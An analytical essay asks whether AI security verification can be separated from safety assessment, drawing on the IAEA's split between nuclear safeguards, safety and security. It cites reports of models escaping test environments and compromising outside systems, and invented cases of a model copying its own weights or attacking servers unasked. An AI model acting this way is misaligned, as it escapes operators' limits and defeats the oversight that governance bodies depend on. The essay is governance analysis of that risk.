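# Can security verification be separated from safety assessment in frontier AI?

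## The nuclear division of work and the question it raises for AI

In nuclear governance, inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check that uranium and plutonium meant for peaceful use do not go into weapons, while national regulators license reactors and work to prevent accidents. People who want governments to oversee frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models of the day, have borrowed from both systems. This raises the question of whether AI governance can also divide the work, with one body checking who holds and uses dangerous models and another judging whether those models are safe.

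Suppose a developer tests a new model and finds that it can break into a well-defended computer network without human help. An inspector who guards against theft and misuse needs that result, because a hostile government would want to steal such a model and a criminal would want to use it. A regulator who guards against accidents also needs it, because the model could do serious damage if it acted outside its instructions. Since both have reason to see the result, the result alone does not determine which official should have it.

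Both nuclear models entered the AI debate in May 2023. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, asked the US Congress that month for a new agency to license large AI models. An article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists likened this agency to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which oversees American nuclear power plants. Days after Altman's request, he and two co-founders proposed an international authority like the IAEA for AI more intelligent than people, according to Quartz. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, soon backed the international proposal, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024).

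More recent proposals tend to combine the two jobs. In October 2026, around 400 scientists, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, called for a single international body to set containment standards for models with advanced cyber skills and keep a registry of significant security incidents. According to Report.az's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* (2026), they also want developers to cut such models off from outside networks at first. This would serve both purposes, because isolating a model protects it from theft and also contains it.

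### Who does what in nuclear governance

In nuclear law, "safeguards" has a narrow meaning. The IAEA describes them in a brochure as technical measures for independently verifying that a state keeps its legal commitment not to divert nuclear material to weapons. Diversion means that the state itself removes material it has declared as peaceful. Because the suspected party is a government, the inspectors come from outside. There are more than 275 of them, and much of their work is comparing records with what is physically present, as in a bank audit.

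A state's duty to accept inspection comes from a safeguards agreement with the IAEA, not from membership of the agency, as the IAEA (2021) explains in a legal brief. By May 2023 the agency had concluded comprehensive agreements with 182 states, according to the IAEA's *Safeguards agreements*, and these cover all nuclear material in a state's peaceful activities. This rule does not apply to the five nuclear-weapon states that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises. They choose which facilities to offer for inspection, and the agency selects from those. This matters for anyone who wants to copy the arrangement for AI, because the United States and China, the two leading AI powers, are both among the five.

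The IAEA's glossary of safety and security terms (2022) defines nuclear safety, by contrast, as proper operating conditions, the prevention of accidents and the mitigation of their consequences, all to protect people and the environment from undue radiation risks. Safety is a national responsibility. Under the *Convention on Nuclear Safety*, adopted in 1994, each party must set up a regulator with adequate authority and keep it separate from any body that promotes nuclear energy. The Convention is a binding treaty, but no foreign inspector enforces it. Parties report on their own performance and review one another's at meetings every three years, which the IAEA's *International legal framework for nuclear safety* (2022) calls peer review. The agency also publishes detailed safety standards, which states may adopt "at their own discretion", according to an IAEA factsheet.

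Nuclear security, the third function, means protection against theft, sabotage, unauthorised access and illegal transfer. As with safety, each state is responsible for security, and the IAEA issues guidance. That guidance is not binding either, according to an IAEA leaflet on legal instruments.

Nuclear practice firmly separates safeguards from safety and security, but the boundary between safety and security is less firm. According to the IAEA glossary, there is "not an exact distinction" between the two. Security deals with intentional acts and safety with harm from radiation whatever its cause, and they overlap in plant design, access controls and emergency plans. Non-proliferation, the purpose of safeguards, lies outside both the agency's safety standards and its security guidance.

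The word "security" can therefore mislead when applied to AI. Security verification means checking that a developer or a state keeps the rules on who may build, hold or use dangerous models. It corresponds most closely to nuclear safeguards, because an outsider checks whether someone has kept a commitment. But it also covers the theft of models, and nuclear practice leaves theft to national security authorities. It therefore combines the two tasks that nuclear institutions separated most firmly. Safety assessment means judging whether a model will cause serious harm that nobody intended and whether its protections are adequate. AI companies often call those protections "safeguards" too, though they have nothing to do with diversion, so "usage filters" is a clearer name.

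### What there is to inspect in AI

The closest thing in AI to nuclear material is the file containing a model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. Anyone who copies the weights has the model. Theft by foreign states is a current worry in Washington. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, the podcast host Rob Wiblin says he thinks it "entirely possible" that the Chinese government is already taking weights from American companies, though he does not document a theft.

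Most of what outsiders know about a model comes from tests. Dangerous-capability evaluations test whether a model can do something gravely harmful, such as carry out a network attack or help make a biological weapon. Propensity evaluations test what the model tends to do without being asked. The distinction matters for the division of work because a thief who takes the weights acquires the model's capabilities and may be able to retrain its tendencies. Propensity results might therefore seem to concern only the safety assessor, while capability results concern both the safety assessor and the security verifier.

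Compute records are inventories of chips and logs of what ran on them, for how long and for whom. They can show that someone trained a large model without showing what the model can do. They resemble a nuclear facility's ledgers more than any test of a model does.

Loss of control occurs when an AI system acts outside its operator's instructions and the operator cannot promptly stop or reverse the action. Report.az noted that the October 2026 call for an international body followed incidents in which models escaped poorly isolated test environments and compromised outside systems. Whether each incident amounted to loss of control depends on how quickly somebody could have stopped it, but in all of them a model did something the law would call an intrusion if a person had done it.

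### Three tests of separability

Whether the two functions can be separated is several questions, which may have different answers. Three tests help distinguish these questions. The tests are a working tool and have no standing in nuclear law.

The first concerns mandates, which are separable if a rule that both bodies can apply assigns every case to one of them. Safeguards have such a rule because they apply to particular materials. A radioactive source that contains no uranium, plutonium or thorium is not subject to safeguards, so if a hospital loses one, the national authorities handle it without the international inspector. For AI, an obvious candidate is a rule based on whether anyone intended harm. Such a rule may sort incidents after they happen, but it is less useful for the network test described above, which finds only that the model could carry out an attack before anyone has done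 so.

The second test is separable evidence, which means that each function can reach its verdict from records the other does not need. The third is separable disclosure, which requires that neither body's reports reveal what the other has to protect, and that neither body use secrecy to withhold information the other needs.

A division of work can pass the first test and fail the second when the mandates are clear but the evidence is shared. After a crash, police and air-accident investigators may both need the same flight recorder, the police to look for a crime and the investigators to find the cause. They may also disagree about disclosure, since the investigators want other airlines to learn what happened and the police want to protect a trial. But shared evidence does not always lead to that disagreement. In the AI case, a laboratory could run the network test once, give the safety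 assessor the full transcript, and tell the inspector only whether the model had crossed an agreed threshold.

The opposite failure is also possible. A model might copy its own weights to an outside server during an assigned task. The inspector could establish from network logs that the weights were sent out, and the assessor could establish from the record of the model's actions how it came to send them, so each would have enough evidence of its own. But the event would be both an unauthorised transfer and an accident, and the rule for assigning cases would have to specify which of the two counts.

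Even when mandates and evidence are sound, assessors and inspectors can disclose too much or too little. A safety assessor who publishes exactly how a usage filter broke also shows attackers how to break it. If an inspectorate learns that a foreign service has copied a model but withholds this to protect its inquiry, the safety assessor will keep judging the model as though the developer's usage filters still applied to everyone using it, when the thief can run it without them.

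### What the nuclear comparison can and cannot carry

For *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Hatz (2025) searched academic databases and the web for English-language work that draws lessons for AI from the nuclear domain, and found 43 pieces that met her criteria. She sorts them by the problem they address: the early years of a transformative technology, international security and strategy, international institutions and agreements, and domestic safety regulation.

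The last two groups match the nuclear division of work. Writers on international agreements turn most often to the IAEA, and verification is their dominant theme. Because software is so hard to monitor, several propose monitoring chips, which are tangible and come from a concentrated supply chain. Writers on domestic regulation look to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the US aviation regulator, and they discuss risk thresholds, liability and incident reporting. Hatz finds the domestic literature quite optimistic, while most analyses of an "IAEA for AI" focus on the limits of the IAEA model.

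This sorting is weak evidence at best that the functions can be separated, because Hatz was classifying problems and did not ask whether their solutions rely on the same facts. The groups also overlap. Proposals for an international body often include setting safety standards alongside inspection. In the domestic group, some authors would let private auditors handle security audits under public oversight and reserve safety-critical model evaluations for a public body, which puts both functions inside a single regulatory system.

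One of the works she reviews is Jeffrey Ding's 2024 study of American cooperation on nuclear safety with the Soviet Union, Russia and China. He found that help with the more complex technologies required close technical work and a high degree of trust, because each side risked exposing sensitive information. So even in the nuclear field, helping a rival prevent accidents can reveal things a state wants to protect.

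Many critics reject the comparison. In *Why the IAEA model may not be best for regulating artificial intelligence*, Stewart (2023) pointed out that nobody had yet established how AI could destroy the world, and argued that states act together only once they agree on what the threat is. According to a Digital Watch summary, *Should IAEA inspire AI governance?*, he also stressed that AI is intangible and dominated by private firms. Afina and Lewis (2023) made a technical objection in *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI*, a comment for Chatham House. They argued that IAEA-style verification would not work for AI because nuclear weapons need special materials that leave measurable traces for inspectors to find, while AI is software with uses throughout the economy.

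The objection has persisted, and AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) adds that the nuclear frame distracts from practical rules for particular sectors. In October 2026, Vadim Kozyulin of the Russian foreign ministry's Diplomatic Academy called an AI counterpart to the IAEA unlikely because the technology's spread is so hard to control (Lenta.ru, *Возможность создания аналога МАГАТЭ в сфере ИИ оценили*, 2026).

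Intangibility is a serious difficulty for an inspector who must find hidden models or prove that none exist, but much less of one for a regulator to whom a developer brings a model for approval. Afina and Lewis recommend safety regulation by something like the US Food and Drug Administration, with staged release, audits and risk assessments. Their objections to the nuclear model apply mostly to safeguards. Stewart's point about unproven dangers is also at least partly out of date. The incidents of 2026 do not show that AI could destroy the world, but they have given governments something more definite to agree about than they had in 2023.

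The critics may also overstate how clear the nuclear distinction was. Röhrlich, a historian of the IAEA, disputes in *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory* that nuclear technology came with a hard line between peaceful and dangerous uses. She observes that most proliferation crises centered on opposing views of where the line was. Negotiators drew it over many years, using instruments that states would accept, which were not always the most reliable. If she is right, the lack of an obvious boundary in AI today does not prove that nobody can negotiate one.

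Hatz answers the critics differently. She accepts most of the differences between the nuclear case and AI but argues that the comparison is still useful, because finding out why a successful nuclear policy would not work for AI teaches us something about AI. This is a sound reason to study the nuclear case, but it does not show that any particular nuclear institution would work for AI.

Model weights are a good example of such a failure. Hatz, citing work by Girish Sastry and colleagues on the governance of computing power, reports that the danger of releasing trained weights has no direct nuclear parallel. An inspector can discover that plutonium has been removed from a store by carefully counting what is left, but cannot discover that a model has been copied this way, because the developer still has all the weights.

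## How well the division works in nuclear governance

A safeguards inspector at a plutonium plant has to find out how much plutonium should be there and how much is, and can do this without forming a view on whether the plant is safe. The national regulator handles safety problems such as corroded pipes and careless operators, which affect the inspector's result only if they cause plutonium to go missing.

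### Counting plutonium

The rules for counting nuclear material are in the IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States Required* (1972), the model for comprehensive safeguards agreements. The model makes accounting for material the fundamental measure and uses containment and surveillance, such as seals and cameras, to supplement it.

The agency divides a facility into "material balance areas". It draws their boundaries so that somebody can measure everything that crosses them and, from time to time, everything inside. For each area and each accounting period, the inspectors then calculate one figure:

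material unaccounted for = (opening inventory + receipts − shipments) − closing inventory

The part in brackets is the book inventory, the amount that should be present according to the records. The closing inventory is the amount people measure. In a full account, receipts also include any plutonium produced at the facility, and shipments also include waste and recorded losses.

Here is an invented plant over one period, with a typical error (one standard deviation) for each measurement.

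| Entry | Plutonium (kg) | Measurement error (kg) |
|---|---|---|
| Opening inventory | 400 | 2 |
| Receipts | 250 | 1 |
| Shipments | 240 | 1 |
| Closing inventory | 404 | 2 |

The books imply 400 + 250 − 240 = 410 kg. The staff find 404 kg, so 6 kg are unaccounted for.

The IAEA's safeguards glossary defines a "significant quantity" of each material as roughly the amount at which the possibility of making a nuclear explosive can't be ruled out. For plutonium it is 8 kg, including an allowance for processing losses. The invented plant's 6 kg is below this threshold, but the figure is uncertain. If the four errors are independent, they combine to √(2² + 1² + 1² + 2²), or about 3.2 kg. Two such errors on either side of 6 kg give a range from about zero to about 12 kg, so the plant may have lost nothing, or it may have lost more than a significant quantity.

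Larger plants make this worse. A plant ten times the size, with the same percentage measurement error, would have a combined error of about 32 kg, or four significant quantities. A state can also exploit the error. The IAEA glossary lists diversion into the unaccounted-for figure as one method of concealment, in which the state removes amounts small enough to pass for measurement error and lets them add up.

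Under the IAEA model, inspectors can therefore go beyond the operator's records by making their own measurements, obtaining duplicate samples and watching the operator calibrate the instruments. They also have to work quickly, at least with the most dangerous forms of nuclear material. The IAEA estimates that a state with its facilities ready could turn plutonium metal into bomb components in 7 to 10 days, but would need one to three months if the plutonium were still in spent fuel.

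This account records an accident as a quantity of material. Suppose that 3 of the missing 6 kg leaked into a sealed cell when a pipe cracked. The operator measures the spill and records it as waste or as an accidental loss, which reduces the unexplained amount to 3 kg. The inspector has to be satisfied that the leaked 3 kg are in the cell. The safety regulator has to find out why the pipe cracked and whether another will. The IAEA model treats theft much the same way, putting it under the same heading as accidental loss.

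However, inspectors cannot ignore accidents altogether. Operators must keep a record of what they did to find the cause and size of an accidental loss, and inspectors may check the possible causes of a gap between the recorded and measured amounts of nuclear material. They may read some of the same papers as an accident investigator, but they can stop once the gap is explained.

Inspectors also don't have to establish a motive. The IAEA model defines the aim as timely detection of diversion to weapons "or for purposes unknown", so unexplained removal is enough. The agency's governing board can also act on a finding that inspectors cannot verify that no diversion took place. The state then has to provide reassurance, even if no one has found a bomb.

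### What the law lets an inspector see

The IAEA Statute of 1956 did not limit the agency to safeguards; it also covers safety standards. Under Article XII, inspectors at projects that the agency assists may check health and safety measures as well as compliance with the ban on military use. States chose a narrower role for the agency in the model agreement they negotiated after the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which accepts safeguards "for the exclusive purpose of verifying" that nuclear material does not go into weapons. This fits Röhrlich's account, in which negotiators drew the boundary.

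Safety appears in the model agreement mostly as a limit on the inspectors. The state tells them the plant's health and safety procedures, which they must follow. They must avoid affecting the plant's safety. They may not operate equipment or give orders to staff, so an inspector who wants a valve opened has to ask the operator.

The IAEA model also restricts what inspectors may learn. The agency can ask only for the minimum information it needs. If a state considers certain design drawings especially sensitive, inspectors can study them on the state's premises without taking copies away. A state can also ask for a special material balance area around a single process step that involves commercial secrets, so that inspectors can measure what goes in and what comes out without studying the process itself. This works only because mass is conserved. If 50 kg go in and 50 kg come out, what happened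 in between is irrelevant to whether material was diverted.

The confidentiality clause bars the agency from publishing information obtained through safeguards or passing it to any state, organisation or person. But the agency may share specifics with its board and with staff who need them for safeguards work. It may publish summaries of the material under safeguards only if the board decides to and the states concerned agree.

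The clause benefits the inspected state but may serve safety less well. An inspector who noticed a badly corroded tank could tell the host government, but on a plain reading of the clause, the agency could not tell a neighbouring country's safety regulator, even if that country lay downwind.

Safety law relies more on openness, since parties to the Convention on Nuclear Safety review one another's reports. But the Convention lets each party withhold information about national security or the physical protection of its plants, and it keeps the debates at review meetings confidential.

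The agency is organised along the same lines. One department handles both nuclear safety and nuclear security, while the inspectors work for a separate Department of Safeguards. The safety and security department includes an Office of Safety and Security Coordination, which was responsible for the IAEA's *The Nuclear Safety and Nuclear Security Interface*, a 2021 report on a meeting of more than 120 officials and operators from 64 states. The office's existence suggests that safety and security need considerable coordination even within one department.

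### When the count is not enough

A perfect count of declared plutonium can't show whether a state has plutonium it never declared. The IAEA learned this in the 1990s, after undeclared material and activities were discovered at undeclared sites in some states with comprehensive safeguards agreements. Until then, according to its glossary, the agency had concentrated on declared material at declared sites.

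The agency responded with the Model Additional Protocol of 1997. A state that accepts the protocol, in addition to its safeguards agreement, gives inspectors more information and more access. If both agreements are in force, the agency can draw what it calls the broader conclusion, that all nuclear material in the state remains in peaceful activities. It first drew this conclusion in 1999.

The broader conclusion requires more judgement than the arithmetic behind the figure of 6 kg, and a state has more room to dispute it. Analysts evaluate all the relevant information the agency has about the state, and they draw the conclusion if they find no sign of diversion, of undeclared production at declared sites or of undeclared material anywhere else. They also identify the technical routes by which the state could acquire material for a weapon, without judging whether it intends to take any of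 them. The IAEA glossary states that absolute assurance is impossible.

Verification remains separate from safety after the change, because a hidden enrichment plant is a violation however safely it operates. But the change weakens the principle of asking states for little information. Under the protocol, a state must describe the use of each building on a nuclear site, research that involves no nuclear material, and its plans for the next ten years. Verifying that nothing is hidden elsewhere takes far more information than verifying what is in a known store, and states prefer to guard much of that information.

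### Safeguards, safety and security on one site

Safety, security and safeguards all meet at the plant, and a small literature, usually labelled "3S", looks at how they can work together there. In *Interfaces among Safety, Security, and Safeguards (3S)*, Sanders, Pope and colleagues (2015) trace most of the friction to access to nuclear material and access to information about it. Safety and security staff both want to keep people away from plutonium, but safeguards inspectors have to get close enough to measure it. All three disciplines need information about the material and gain from sharing it, but security staff restrict some of it.

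Sanders and colleagues then went through the model agreement paragraph by paragraph and marked where each safeguards requirement might conflict with security or safety and where it might help. They marked most of the paragraphs on accounting records and reports as conflicting with security but benefiting safety, and did the same for the information that states supply under the Additional Protocol. They marked unannounced inspections as conflicting with both. They call these judgements subjective and say that they depend on the type of facility, so the table is more useful for finding possible conflicts than for measuring them. Still, in the table, safeguards requirements for information conflict with security far more than with safety, as one would expect if plutonium records could help a thief but don't make a facility less safe.

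The International Nuclear Safety Group, an expert panel that advises the IAEA, took a similar view in the IAEA report *The Interface Between Safety and Security at Nuclear Power Plants* (2010). It left safeguards out of its study because they "do not typically present similar interfaces with safety". This is useful but limited evidence for the separation, because the panel was writing about power plants, where, by its own account, there is little opportunity for diversion unless the plant uses fresh fuel containing plutonium. The evidence applies less to enrichment and reprocessing plants, which concern inspectors most. Sanders and colleagues also note that the pairing of safeguards and safety has received far less attention than the other two pairings, so the apparent lack of conflict may partly reflect a lack of study.

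Safety and security measures sometimes help each other and sometimes interfere. A reinforced containment building keeps radiation in and attackers out, but a barrier that delays an intruder also delays the fire brigade and may trap staff who are trying to get out. The IAEA panel adds that guards may choose a firing position that puts equipment needed for a safe shutdown in their line of fire. During an attack, security forces might also keep operators out of rooms they must reach to keep the reactor cool.

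These conflicts arise even when both sides understand their jobs. A locked door improves security but hinders evacuation, so somebody with authority over both has to decide how it opens. The panel therefore recommends that each site have a single management structure with final responsibility for safety and security.

The panel is less definite about how governments should organise regulation. Many countries see advantages in a single regulator for safety and security, and the panel considers consultation essential where the regulators are separate. Participants at the 2018 meeting behind the 2021 IAEA report cautioned that staff in a merged organisation can still work in isolation, and may then make decisions without understanding the other side's needs. The report is a summary of views, not a consensus, but the caution applies to any proposal to fix poor coordination by creating a single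 agency.

The boundary between safety and security is also unclear when an alarm first goes off, which is when it matters most, because operators may not know whether the cause is an accident or sabotage. In its report *Interfaces between Nuclear Safety and Nuclear Security* (2019), WENRA, the association of western Europe's nuclear safety authorities, recommends treating an event as "cause agnostic until the initiator is confirmed", meaning that responders should not classify it as a safety or security event until they know what started it. Sorting events by intent therefore works for the investigation afterwards, but it cannot determine who should respond in the first hour.

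### Openness against secrecy

Safety engineers want other plants to hear about every failure so that nobody repeats it, while security officers want as few people as possible to know where a plant is weak. WENRA's examples of what security staff share only within a small group are the number of guards, their response times and the attack scenarios they prepare for. It also points out that security staff need to learn from incidents, so they cannot keep everything to themselves.

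Safety documents and security documents often have the same contents, so a plant cannot simply publish the first and lock up the second. A probabilistic safety analysis identifies which combinations of failures would lead to a large release of radiation, and how likely each one is. The IAEA panel observes that a saboteur could use the same analysis to find a path to serious damage. The panel's general rule is openness for most safety information and confidentiality for most security information, with exceptions left to managers' judgement.

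According to the 2021 IAEA report, authorities in some states are legally required to publish documents such as a preliminary safety report, which can include a detailed description of a plant's design and layout. Participants also worried that individually harmless pieces of safety information could pose a security risk when combined. Some participants said that security can also hinder safety, because the "need to know" principle makes it harder for installations to share the operating experience that accident prevention depends on.

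After the attacks of September 2001, security concerns led the United States to give up some outside scrutiny of nuclear safety. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission took its public website offline that October and later restored it with a good deal of material missing. This was understandable, since an attacker could have used plant descriptions, but an independent engineer checking the regulator's work would have needed many of the same descriptions. The safety case for publishing them hadn't changed, but the security concern outweighed it.

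Information can leak in the opposite direction, from inspectors to a government. After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Special Commission looked for Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and its missiles, while the IAEA dealt with the nuclear programme. Early in 1999, American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used the commission's work to eavesdrop on Iraqi communications. Iraq had complained of spying for years, and the reports made its complaint much harder to dismiss. The Security Council replaced the commission at the end of that year.

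The special commission relied heavily on experts lent by governments that had their own interests. The IAEA model partly addresses this problem by letting a state object to individual inspectors, and the agency must then propose others. The model also includes the confidentiality clause, but the inspected state usually cannot check whether the agency complies with it.

Iran's dispute with the IAEA in 2025 was partly about confidentiality. The IAEA's text of Iran's safeguards agreement contains the standard confidentiality clause. Iranian officials nevertheless accused the agency of passing confidential information to Israel. The accusation does not prove a leak and is weaker evidence than the Iraqi case, but it shows how vulnerable an inspectorate is to such claims. To clear itself fully, the agency might have to reveal what it collected and who saw it, which is the kind of information the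 clause obliges it to protect.

### The three tests applied

The nuclear division between safeguards and safety does well on mandates, though not by giving every case to one function, as the first test requires. Nuclear law is more successful at dividing questions between bodies than at dividing events. When plutonium disappears from a plant, the inspector, the police and the safety regulator may all investigate. They can do so without getting in each other's way because each has a different question to answer: how much is missing, who took it, and whether anybody is in danger. The inspector does not have to wait for the police, because the material account records the same loss whoever is to blame.

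Safety and security mandates are harder to separate. The WENRA advice implies that nobody can apply the rule about intent when an event begins. States manage this with joint plans and exercises, and often with a single regulator for both.

Nuclear practice cannot meet the second test, which requires separate records for each verdict. Sanders and colleagues state that safety, security and safeguards all need information about the material. Inspectors also examine plant designs, including the layout and the flow of material, and a safety regulator would want much of the same information. The nuclear system does meet a weaker condition. Its functions share many facts, but an inspector can judge whether material has been diverted without an analysis of what might go wrong in the plant, and a safety regulator can judge the cooling system without knowing how much material is unaccounted for. This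 weaker condition may be the fairer one to apply to AI, since the nuclear model meets it.

Results are most mixed for disclosure. The rules between inspectors and inspected states are careful and in places ingenious, as with the special area around a secret process, but they depend on trust, and the Iraqi case shows how an inspection can lose it. Safety and security permanently conflict over disclosure, because a document that explains how a plant could fail also shows an attacker how to sabotage it.

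The division between safeguards and safety therefore depends on specific circumstances. Plutonium is a physical substance, so removing some from a store leaves less there. The promise that states made is also easy to check, because it concerns where the material goes. If states had instead promised never to run a reactor that could melt down, the international inspector would have needed the full accident analysis, leaving little for a separate safety regulator to do. A rule that restricts AI models according to what they can do is closer to that hypothetical promise.

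## Conceptual arguments for a line between AI safety and AI security

A nuclear inspector's mandate starts from a list of materials. AI has no such list, so giving security verification and safety assessment to different bodies requires another way to decide which cases belong to which. The definitions that researchers and agencies already use suggest three possible criteria: whether somebody intended harm, what needs protection, and who or what acted.

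Four invented cases make the rules easier to compare. A thief copies a model's weights from the developer's servers. A user gets a model to write malicious software. A model breaks into another company's server during an ordinary task, without being asked. A model copies its own weights to a machine that the developer doesn't control.

### Sorting by intent

Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025) argue in *AI Safety vs. AI Security* that intent should mark the boundary between the two. They define AI safety as a system's ability to avoid causing unintended harm to people, environments or institutions, and AI security as its resilience to intentional attacks on its data, algorithms or operations.

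Lin and colleagues illustrate the difference between safety and security with a message that Alice sends to Bob over a noisy line. She adds a checksum, a short number that anyone can compute from the message by a public formula. Bob computes the checksum of the message he receives and checks that it matches the one that came with it. Suppose the message is the digits 4, 1 and 7, and the checksum is the last digit of their sum, 2. (The paper's formula is more elaborate, but the principle is the same.) If noise turns the 7 into a 3, the digits add up to 8 and Bob notices the error. But if Eve wants to change the message on purpose, she can replace the 4 with a 9, compute the new checksum, 7, and send both, and Bob's check will pass.

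To stop Eve, Alice needs a message authentication code, S = MAC(m, k), computed from the message m and a secret key k that only she and Bob have. Without k, Eve can't produce the right code for her altered message. Lin and colleagues conclude that safety and security need different "toolboxes", because a defence against chance fails against an intelligent opponent.

The example also implies, though they do not say so, that an authentication code catches noise, since a message that changes for any reason will almost certainly no longer match its code. But a mismatch tells Bob only that something changed, so he still doesn't know whether to repair the line or look for Eve.

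Under the intent rule, the theft of weights is a security case. The unasked attack and the self-copying are safety cases, because Lin and colleagues count misaligned objectives as a safety problem and list only people as adversaries: hackers, criminal organisations, state-sponsored actors and malicious insiders. In-Q-Tel (2026), an investor that works with American intelligence agencies, sorts AI incidents in much the same way in a set of slides, listing "unauthorized decisions" as unintentional, alongside user error. Anyone who thinks a model can have intentions would have to classify the attack and the self-copying as security cases, so the rule works only if it specifies human intent.

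A user who asks a model for malicious software is harder to classify. Lin and colleagues treat deliberate misuse as a security matter, and their main example is an attacker who gets past a model's filters with prompt injection, meaning text crafted to override the model's instructions. But if the model has no filter and simply does what the user asks, the user has not attacked its data, algorithms or operations, so the definition of security does not cover the case. The definition of safety doesn't cover it either, because the user intended the harm. The developer's lack of intent does not make it a safety matter, since developers don't intend thefts either, and theft is a security matter.

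This gap exists because the two definitions differ in both the intent behind the harm and its target. Safety covers unintended harm to the world, and security covers intended harm to the system. Neither covers intended harm to the world through a system that is working normally, or unintended harm to the system, such as when an employee puts the weights on a public server by mistake.

If an employee publishes model weights by mistake, hostile governments can still download them. This matters for security verification because an inspector who had to wait for proof of a motive would be at a disadvantage that nuclear inspectors don't have.

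Lin and colleagues acknowledge that safety and security failures can cause each other. An attacker who hijacks a self-driving car has breached its security, and the crash that follows is a safety failure. Conversely, a model that trusts its inputs too readily has a safety flaw that makes prompt injection easier. A patch for one weakness may also open another. Even an emergency shutdown mechanism, which is a safety device, needs protection from tampering.

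These connections do not make the rule useless, because a safety flaw can contribute to a security breach without becoming a security matter itself. But a rule for assigning cases has to specify which cause determines the assignment. Lin and colleagues use the origin of the risk. The security body would therefore handle the hijacked car, even though someone would still have to ask why the car had no safe way to stop.

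### Sorting by what needs protection

A rule that ignores motive would separate security from safety only by what is in danger. Security would mean protecting the model from outside threats, and safety would mean preventing the model from harming the world.

The January 2025 International AI Safety Report, an expert review led by Yoshua Bengio, defines safety much more broadly than security. As Lin and colleagues quote it, security means resilience to "technical interference", such as cyberattacks or leaks of a model's source code. Safety includes preventing AI from "being used for nefarious purposes", so it covers a user who asks a model for malicious software. Lin and colleagues object that this broad meaning obscures the difference between accidents and attacks, which makes it harder to match remedies to risks. They trace it to the field's early concern with protecting humanity from very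 powerful future systems, when it mattered less whether the harm began with a flaw or an enemy. The broad meaning does at least classify cases consistently, since misuse harms the world whether or not the user had to defeat a filter first.

American officials are considering a similar arrangement. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes technical standards, held a workshop on AI incidents in May 2026. Its bulletin on the results, *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), distinguishes attacks that target AI systems from harms caused by misuse, malfunction or unintended actions. NIST may divide its revised guidance accordingly, with a Part A on cybersecurity incidents and possibly a Part B on the rest, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. "SI" stands for "super intelligence", the term federal agencies must use in place of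 "artificial intelligence" under an executive order, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*.

The details of such a definition can cause trouble. In June 2024 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) held its first exercise on AI incidents. According to SecurityWeek, it concentrated on incidents that endanger the confidentiality, integrity or availability of an AI system or of related systems and information. This covers both a model that copies its own weights and a thief who copies them, because it does not depend on who did it. However, an incident also had to be serious enough to disrupt the system's behaviour. Read literally, the definition therefore leaves out the most obvious security case, a thief who quietly copies the weights without disrupting the model. The definition applied only to one exercise, but someone drafting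 a law could easily repeat the mistake by assuming that attackers always try to disrupt an AI model.

Self-copying is the difficult case for this rule, because it endangers the weights and the world at once, so both bodies have a claim.

### Sorting by who or what acted

If the AI system were added to Lin and colleagues' list of adversaries, the list could serve on its own as a rule for assigning cases. Each case would go to a body that deals with states, one that deals with outsiders and insiders, or one that deals with the AI system itself. This resembles the nuclear division between international inspectors and national authorities.

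It also clearly covers a government that breaks an agreement by training a forbidden model of its own. Lin and colleagues would not count such a government as an adversary, because it has not attacked anyone's system. Their "AI security" is closer to nuclear security than to nuclear safeguards, and a verification agreement between states would need to cover more than their term does.

The actor rule is weak because it requires somebody to identify the actor. Investigators who trace a theft to a rented server may need months to find out whether a criminal or an intelligence service rented it, and may never succeed. An insider could also tell a model to copy its weights to an outside machine. The network log would show a transfer by the model, so investigators could identify the insider only from the record of the model's instructions.

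The table shows where each rule sends the four cases if investigators know all the facts.

| Case | By intent | By what needs protection | By who or what acted |
|---|---|---|---|
| A thief copies the weights | Security | Security | Security, with a separate body if the thief works for a state |
| A user gets malicious software | Security if the user attacks the model's filters, otherwise unclear | Safety | Security |
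| A model attacks a third party unasked | Safety | Safety | Safety |
| A model copies its own weights | Safety | Both | Safety |

A law or treaty could settle the disagreement about misuse by assigning misuse to either body, and both could apply the decision because they would agree about what had happened. The disagreement about self-copying is harder to settle this way, since a verifier responsible for knowing who holds the weights can't disregard a copy just because a model made it.

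Other classifications don't match any of the three rules. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), from the Beijing-based World Internet Conference, treats loss of control, self-replication and the proliferation of dangerous capabilities as one category of catastrophic risk, and puts misuse in another category with crime. Stolen weights are an obvious route to proliferation, so the theft and the self-copying would probably fall in the same category. This classification groups risks by consequence instead of cause, which may be more useful to someone who has to find the missing copy.

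### The American definition of a control incident

In October 2026, after several laboratories' models had escaped from tests that summer, NIST, CISA and the NSA, the American signals-intelligence agency, published advice on such events. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* lists ten voluntary practices, mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents with little human supervision. An agent here is an AI system that uses software tools to act on its own.

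The three agencies define a "control incident" as one in which agents take "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise the limits an operator has set on a task, or the measures that keep humans in charge. An action is uninstructed if neither the operator nor "any adversarial source" directed the agent to take it.

According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, the agencies contrast this with the definition of a cybersecurity incident in American law, in which a system or its information is the target. In a control incident, the AI system is the source. Their examples include unauthorised payments and movements of physical machinery as well as computer intrusions. The definition therefore draws on all three rules: no person intended the action, the danger runs from the model to the world, and the actor is the system.

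The definition depends only on whether somebody directed the model, so nobody has to decide whether a model can intend anything. The unasked attack and the self-copying both qualify if they are significant and breach the operator's limits. The Vanguard USA notes that the agencies tell operators to watch channels for copying weights with particular care. Theft by a person and misuse by a malicious user do not qualify. The agencies also exclude actions that result from prompt injection or a deliberate backdoor, because they treat such actions as instructed. A backdoored model has usually been trained to misbehave when it meets a secret signal.

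The categories still overlap. If an agent breaks into another company's server without being instructed to, the event is a control incident for the agent's developer and a cybersecurity incident for the other company. This is sensible, but it means that the event does not fall to a single body under the definition.

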